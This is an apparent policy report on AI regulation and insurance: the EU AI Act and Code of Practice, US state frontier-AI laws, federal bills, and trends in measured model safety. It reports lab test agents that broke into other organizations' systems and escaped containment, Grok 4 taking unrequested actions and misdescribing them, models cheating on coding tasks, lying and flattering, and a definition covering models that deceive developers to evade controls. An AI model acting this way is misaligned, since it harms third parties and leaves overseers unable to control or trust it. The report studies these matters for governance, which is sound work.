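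Insurers have only modest influence over AI developers through the policies they sell them. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Much larger policies could lead developers to invest too little in safety. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds this result in a model where insurance covers every loss and the AI provider pays nothing. Making the provider bear part of each loss reduces the underinvestment. For frontier AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors a narrow but demanding insurance requirement over a broad and shallow one.

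### Caution or unpaid victims

An exclusion can make a business more careful, because the business must pay for any excluded harm itself. It might add safeguards or delay using AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption over concerns about errors, but this finding does not show that exclusions were the reason.

A judgment-proof business has less reason to be careful, and an exclusion can also leave its victims unpaid. Suppose a company with $100,000 in assets uses an AI agent that causes a $1 million injury. An insurer might have paid the whole claim under ordinary liability coverage, but if the policy excludes the claim, the victim can collect at most $100,000 from the company.

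The company may not recover much from its AI supplier either. OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, although OpenAI separately protects customers against intellectual property claims. A business that paid $5,000 in that period could therefore recover at most $5,000 under the contract after a serious injury. The victim could try suing OpenAI directly, but would have to prove that its model caused the harm.

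Better coverage may develop without government help. Allen reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider fears about AI's insurability exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialized market to develop as one did for cyber insurance. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, far longer than AI developers keep a model on sale.

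## The EU AI Act and what companies did under it

An insurer can set safety conditions only for companies that want its policy, but a government can set them for every company that sells in its market. The European Union did this in the AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, and also covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. Most of the duties were to start later, in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of them.

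### Duties on models and on uses

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. A company that provides one must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. These duties hardly affect how a model behaves.

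The Act places heavier duties on providers of the most advanced models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

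The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. A company that sells a hiring system must manage the system's risks, make sure it keeps logs and is suitably accurate, and allow for human oversight. These duties could protect people whom market pressure protects poorly, such as job applicants.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI in products such as medical devices.

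| Duty | Original start | Start under the amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that manipulates people in seriously harmful ways | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose and systemic-risk models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale |
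| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children or of non-consenting people | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Act gives developers extra time, until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the lawsuits against the company, from ChatGPT 18 months before that deadline.

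A high-risk system already on sale when the Act's duties for such systems begin can be exempt from most of them until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it. A company could therefore release a hiring system in November 2027 and sell the same version for years without meeting most of those duties. This gives companies a reason to release early and avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

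### From the first tests to an incident report

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models only briefly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to frontier developers.

A developer that follows the Code first writes a safety framework. It defines levels of dangerous capability, such as how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each level requires. At least one level must be beyond what the model can do now, and the developer estimates when its models will reach it. The developer sends an unredacted copy of the framework to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties.

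The developer runs quick tests at chosen points during training, such as when the computing used passes a certain amount. Before release, the developer does a full assessment, which must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model with the best available methods, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

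The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for mistakes such as tests that underestimate the model. If the risk is too high, the developer must not develop, sell or use the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. This is the Code's most demanding rule, but each developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so a cautious company may have to stop where a reckless one can continue, unless the AI Office challenges the reckless company's reasoning.

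By the day a model is released, its developer should give the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release it and includes at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test. A developer acting in good faith can send a short version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The developer must also give outside evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning, where they might notice that the model has recognized a test.

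A developer must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with a limit of 5 days for a cyberattack involving the model and 10 for a death. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the deadline could not have exposed the April incident that Anthropic overlooked until July. Under the Code, however, developers are also supposed to search for incidents in places such as news reports and research papers.

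### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. TechInformed reported that Meta had called the Code too restrictive and said Europe was going "down the wrong path". The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list.

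A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. CSET says regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but under the 2026 amendment codes of practice grant no such presumption, so Meta may have given up less than it seemed by not signing.

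xAI's record shows how little a signature can reveal about a product. The company announced that it would sign on July 31, 2025 (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)), three weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts and five months before the scandal over its sexualized images. Neither kind of failure fits easily into the four risks that the Code requires every developer to assess.

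### The first four months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce risks. It can also fine the company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The AI Office can also restrict a model's access to the market (Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026)). Losing access to European customers may be the more serious threat to a company that can afford almost any fine.

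The Commission has so far mostly requested information. In August it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

OpenAI and Anthropic then had to explain how their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests that summer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

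On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or not until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet opened a formal case over incidents that the companies had disclosed in July.

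The AI Office has few people for this work. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, it has 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for AI safety alone. In April, Anthropic moved about as many product engineers to security and related work as the entire AI Office employs. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget.

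Insiders can also report violations to the Office through an online whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee who knows that a company skipped a test could reveal a risk that outside inspectors would miss.

Political pressure could make fines less likely even when the Office has the evidence. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. If companies conclude that the Commission is afraid to fine them, the expected penalty falls, whatever the legal maximum is.

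### Whether an escaped test agent counts as research

The Act does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue these exemptions put the summer's tests outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

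The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents that broke into Hugging Face contained, so on a literal reading its test would still be exempt. A company that deliberately tested an agent on the open internet would then have to follow the Act, while one that let an agent escape by accident would not. A court might well reject that reading because of this result.

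The exemption is also weaker for any tested model that customers were already using, since the duty to manage a model's risks continues after release. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its tests, so it could argue that it was testing something different from what customers used. But the Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, expects developers to consider versions with few safeguards when they assess a model's risks. The Code covers development before and after release, but it is voluntary, so breaking it is not automatically a breach of the Act.

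Lawyers anticipated this problem. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI testing organization Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) gives four arguments that the Act covers models a company uses internally, then examines objections, including the research exemption. If the exemption is broad, the Act protects a developer's customers better than it protects strangers whom an experimental agent might attack. A developer could also keep a dangerous model out of the Commission's reach by using it only in-house.

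### Changed documents and changed models

Several developers had written safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In April 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft of the Code with AI companies' public documents. For most of the draft's safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. The Code therefore consisted largely of promises that some companies had already made. Including those promises in the Code could still matter if a company later wants to abandon one because of competition, since it would have to explain the change to a regulator.

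The law may have had more effect on xAI's documents. The company published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released it in August, three weeks after announcing it would sign the Code's safety chapter. The timing suggests that the Code hastened the release. Grok's image scandal began about four months later, so the final framework did not guarantee a safer product.

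Outside researchers can't easily check whether companies follow the Code, because the detailed reports on each model go to the AI Office and the public sees a summary at most. The Office rejected what OpenAI and Anthropic first sent, and this is the best available evidence about the quality of companies' disclosures. The rejection suggests that even signatories known for safety research do not volunteer everything a regulator wants, though it doesn't show that their models were unsafe.

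The best-known delays of AI products in the EU came from laws other than the AI Act. Google released Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American release, because Ireland's privacy regulator had objected. In Italy, the privacy regulator had ChatGPT taken offline for about a month in 2023, and OpenAI then added an age check and a way for people to object to training on their data. Apple postponed its AI features in the EU, blaming a competition law. These cases show that European regulators can slow a release or change the service around a model, but they don't show that the model became safer in the meantime.

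Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, which makes the Act's effect on model behavior hard to measure. A safeguard required in Europe may also protect Americans, but that leaves no unregulated version for comparison. It is also hard to tell how much the Act influenced the companies' responses to the agent incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were already investigating the incidents in July, before the Commission had enforcement powers, although both knew those powers would begin within days.

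The ban on AI-made sexual images should be easier to evaluate because it concerns what a system produces. It covers tools built to make such images, as well as any system that predictably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Reuters reporters tested whether Grok would make such images in January 2026, and they could repeat the test now that the ban has begun.

### Two directives on liability

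Europeans injured by AI will soon find it easier to sue. EU countries must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, which settles for Europe much of what the judge in Garcia's case against Character.AI had to decide under Florida law. Manufacturers are strictly liable when defects cause death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, or the loss of property or data that the victim did not use only for work.

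The directive also helps victims prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. A bereaved family would still have to show that a chatbot probably contributed to a death. The new rules cover only products that go on the market after December 9.

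Many other losses fall outside the directive. It would not compensate someone like Jake Moffatt, who lost money because of an airline chatbot's mistake, or a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some people harmed by AI sue those at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. That same week, US Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against excessive regulation of AI. EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen denied that American pressure had prompted the withdrawal and said the EU wanted to encourage investment.

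The rejected applicant now cannot rely on the liability directive, and the duties on high-risk hiring systems will not apply until December 2027. The postponement could also weaken some product liability cases. A court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury, but only once that rule applies.

### Competition and the postponed rules

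According to the July amendment, the high-risk duties were postponed because the bodies writing the technical standards were behind schedule and governments were late in setting up national authorities. This reason is credible, since a company cannot easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

Concern about competitiveness also contributed to the delay. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the delay as part of a wider program to simplify EU rules, which the Commission had promoted as a way to make European companies more competitive. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

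The amendment delayed only the duties on high-risk uses and on marking AI content. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule, and the amendment did not suspend them (Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). Fear of losing the AI race does not seem to have decided which duties to postpone, because it would have favored delaying those on frontier developers, who compete hardest on speed. Political influence may explain the choice better. The high-risk duties would burden many European manufacturers, banks and employers, who have more influence over their own governments than frontier developers, most of which are American. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter also assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

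The negotiators who agreed on the delay in May 2026 also agreed to ban "nudifier" apps (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). Months earlier, the public had seen in Grok's images what such a ban would prevent. Applicants whom a hiring system wrongly rejects usually never find out why, and the postponed rules include those meant to prevent that.

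## US state laws and the fight over them

Congress has passed nothing like the EU's AI Act, so American states have written their own rules. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, and several states regulate products such as companion chatbots and hiring systems.

### Three laws from one template

California's first attempt was much stricter than its present law. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe damage, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, according to an analysis for the State Assembly.

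New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table summarizes the statutes, based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

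| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
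| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; register and help pay for oversight | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | January 1, 2027 for registration; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |

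The central duty in each law is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, but the developer decides what to say about each one. California can therefore fine a company for skipping a test only if the company promised that test in its framework. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

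Most of the remaining duties require only disclosure. A large developer must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. This last duty applies to models that have not been released, and lawyers still dispute how far the EU's AI Act covers those.

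SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection could expose some hidden harm, because safety staff may know about a skipped test long before a regulator does. The RAISE Act has no comparable section.

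Under all three laws, a start-up that trains a frontier model must report critical incidents whatever its revenue, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

Illinois goes furthest in checking developers' documents. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must examine its unredacted documents every year and describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the audit. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

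### The attack that California's law did not cover

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A "critical safety incident" usually requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic event, defined as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. An agent that escaped and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone would not meet those tests. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

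New York and Illinois copied this definition. Their reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but neither deadline applies to events outside the definition. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore go unreported under all three laws.

The failure did lead to political action. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August, though it had opposed SB 53 before it became law. OpenAI had just expanded its own monitoring, so it had a commercial reason to want its rivals to bear the same expense. The request is still evidence that a visible failure can change what a developer will accept.

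In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, he announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such plans do not bind developers until the state turns them into rules.

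Without waiting for new rules, California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI about its security, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines.

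### What companies did under SB 53

Companies have produced the documents that SB 53 requires. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. But the leading developers had written voluntary frameworks years earlier, as the legislature noted in the law. The law's clearest effect is to give these frameworks legal force.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary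 commitment.

The same law may encourage companies to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one and a company can't be fined for abandoning an ambitious safeguard it never promised. Also in February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to hold back training if its safeguards were not ready, partly because competitors were moving ahead. SB 53 requires developers to explain changes to their frameworks, but it does not let the state reject a weaker framework.

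Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual summary, with companies' names removed, is not due until January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. A low number could mean that models behaved well, that companies overlooked incidents or that few events met the definition.

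In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) defends starting with disclosure. She argues that rules written too early may lock in ineffective safeguards, while waiting leaves the public exposed, so California lets companies choose their methods and collects evidence for later laws. She also says that the state must get better at evaluating models and ensure that it learns of serious incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, the whole approach seems to depend on incident reporting, because the state cannot learn from events that nobody has to report.

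### Ten minutes of revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The comparison below uses that amount for illustration and shows maximum fines, though a court could impose much less.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it at $50 billion a year |
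|---|---|---|
| First violation in any of the three states | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | About half an hour |
| First violation under New York's original bill | $10 million | Under 2 hours |
| Later violation under New York's original bill | $30 million | About 5 hours |
| 3% of revenue, as under the EU's AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

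The maximum European fine is 1,500 times California's. California could fine a company for several violations at once, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping a required assessment lets a company release a model one week earlier, and that the new model raises its revenue by 1%. The extra week is worth almost $10 million. Even a company certain to pay California's maximum fine would profit from skipping the assessment. At the European maximum, a 1% chance of a fine would make skipping it unprofitable.

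A flat fine is also hardest on the smallest companies it covers. A $1 million fine equals more than 17 hours of revenue for a developer that takes in just over $500 million a year, which is a hundred times the burden on a company of OpenAI's size.

A violation can have consequences beyond fines. An enforcement action can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may help private plaintiffs. A family suing for negligence could point to a safeguard the company had promised but left out. A company preparing to sell shares might have to warn investors about the case, and a cautious business customer might delay a purchase. In Illinois, customers and insurers will be able to read the auditor's findings.

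These indirect costs could greatly exceed $1 million, but only if someone discovers the violation and cares about it. They are likely to be largest after a public disaster and smallest for a skipped assessment that caused no visible harm. The state laws therefore strengthen the other pressures on a developer much more than they deter it on their own.

The fine for failing to register is even smaller than the fine for breaking a framework. New York can fine a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The state will publish a list of registered developers, and for a well-known company, being missing from it would probably be a bigger problem than the fine.

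### Laws on chatbots and automated decisions

Some state laws apply to a finished product regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. These laws are more likely to require a change in what users see.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. An operator must have a procedure to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. The operator must also make certain disclosures, such as telling users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human.

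New York's rules on AI companions took effect in November 2025. They require operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help, and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

An injured user can sue under SB 243 for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A thousand violations would equal SB 53's maximum fine, and a popular chatbot could easily reach that number. Private plaintiffs can also sue without persuading an attorney general to act. SB 243 is therefore potentially the more expensive law to break, though each plaintiff has to show an injury caused by the violation.

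Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors and ChatGPT's age prediction came soon after California enacted SB 243. The law did not explicitly require either, but it was probably one of several pressures behind them, along with the lawsuits.

Colorado passed an act in 2024 to regulate AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses would also have had to assess each system's impact and offer people a way to appeal. The act was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps notices, explanations and human review of adverse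 decisions. The businesses that would have had to comply had resisted the original duties, as happened with Europe's postponed rules on hiring systems.

### How the industry weakened the bills

*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. In New York, industry pressure led Governor Kathy Hochul to scale back the bill the legislature had passed, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews).

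New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original maximums are less than a day's revenue for the largest developers, so the cut is unlikely to have been the opponents' main goal. The original bill also prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits that ban, which was the only rule that could have stopped a release, and is mainly about documents.

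The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company whose carelessness caused a catastrophe could therefore have avoided paying damages by publishing those two documents. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, contains no such shield and leaves people's other legal rights intact.

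The industry also spends on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI regulation.

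Anthropic's donation alone is 20 times the maximum fine under SB 53. Spending on this scale makes more sense as an attempt to influence future laws than as a response to current penalties. Future laws could delay products or make developers liable for much larger amounts. Spending against one bill's sponsor may also discourage legislators in other states from introducing their own bills, even if that sponsor wins.

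### The case for one national rule

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the effect depends largely on whether courts agree with the agencies. Duball reports that by October 2026 AI companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had proposed.

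There is a serious argument behind the order's warning of "50 discordant" state standards. A developer usually sells one model to the whole country, so the strictest large state can set policy for people who have no vote there. Fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would burden a small company far more than OpenAI, and the spending on lawyers might not improve safety. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and the federal government has intelligence and weapons experts that a state emergency office lacks.

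For frontier developers, however, the three existing laws are nearly identical. They share thresholds and incident definitions, and each lets a company meet some duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The patchwork complaint is more convincing for chatbots and automated decisions, where states use different definitions and smaller companies have to comply.

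The strength of whatever replaces the state laws matters more than the simplicity of a single national rule. A federal law with equally strong duties would simplify compliance and protect people in every state. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, it would remove most of the binding, though weak, US rules on frontier models.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required evaluators to have a license. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the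 wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The draft suggests that Anthropic, although known for supporting regulation, still prefers rules that seldom interrupt a release.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three larger federal proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, much as the FAA must approve a new aircraft.

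The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The liability provision could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which California's reporting rule did not cover. The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligent AI. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

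## Whether measured model behavior became safer

The most direct evidence of whether models became safer comes from running the same tests on successive models, since customers, courts and legislators can all demand safer AI without any model behaving better. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, finds this evidence encouraging. He argues that the pressure to release new models also gave companies powerful incentives to improve alignment (getting models to do what their developers and users intend). Boudry adopted the claim, calling it "domestication working as advertised", because it fits his view that people still control which AI systems spread.

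### The scores behind the claim

Rinehart relies on Petri, an automated audit that Anthropic released in October 2025. An AI model called the auditor receives a short description of a scenario, such as an AI system facing shutdown, then acts it out over several turns and tries to draw the tested model into misbehaving. Another model then scores the conversation for deception, help with misuse and other faults.

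Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has the most complete results. Two auditors put each model through 181 scenarios, and three judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored each model's 362 conversations. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025, did best and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misdescribing them. Rinehart also excludes xAI from his claim.

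The improvement was fast. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and that Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. But the starting point was unusually bad, because developers had recently begun to train models much more heavily by rewarding successful attempts, and several of the resulting models cheated on programming tasks or lied. Some of the progress in 2025 therefore came from fixing problems that this training had caused.

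These results support Rinehart's claim that models improved but not his explanation. He shows only that models improved while companies were competing, and he doesn't compare companies under more and less competition. Anthropic also uses such audits to decide what to fix, so its models partly learn to do well on this kind of test. Leike calls the audit the best measure available but a very imperfect one.

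### False statements, flattery and users in crisis

Factual accuracy has not improved steadily. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, its reasoning model o1 gave false answers 16% of the time. Its more capable successor o3, released in April 2025, did so 33% of the time. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made false claims at a rate 65% lower than o3's when it reasoned before answering. That figure comes from a different test, so it can't be compared directly with the PersonQA results.

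AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes an independent measurement of accuracy in conversations where models tried to change people's political views. The leading companies' models were about as accurate as much smaller ones, and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. People seldom ask a chatbot to persuade them, so the accuracy of ordinary answers may have improved more than these results suggest. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the reasoning models resisted misuse better but could still make things up.

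Conlon and Schwardmann compared models and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, despite OpenAI's attempts to make ChatGPT less flattering. Changes in test wording can also distort the scores. In April 2026 AISI reported that a model's sycophancy depends partly on how the user phrases a message, so a tester who rewords the questions between model generations could record an improvement even if the newer model is no less sycophantic.

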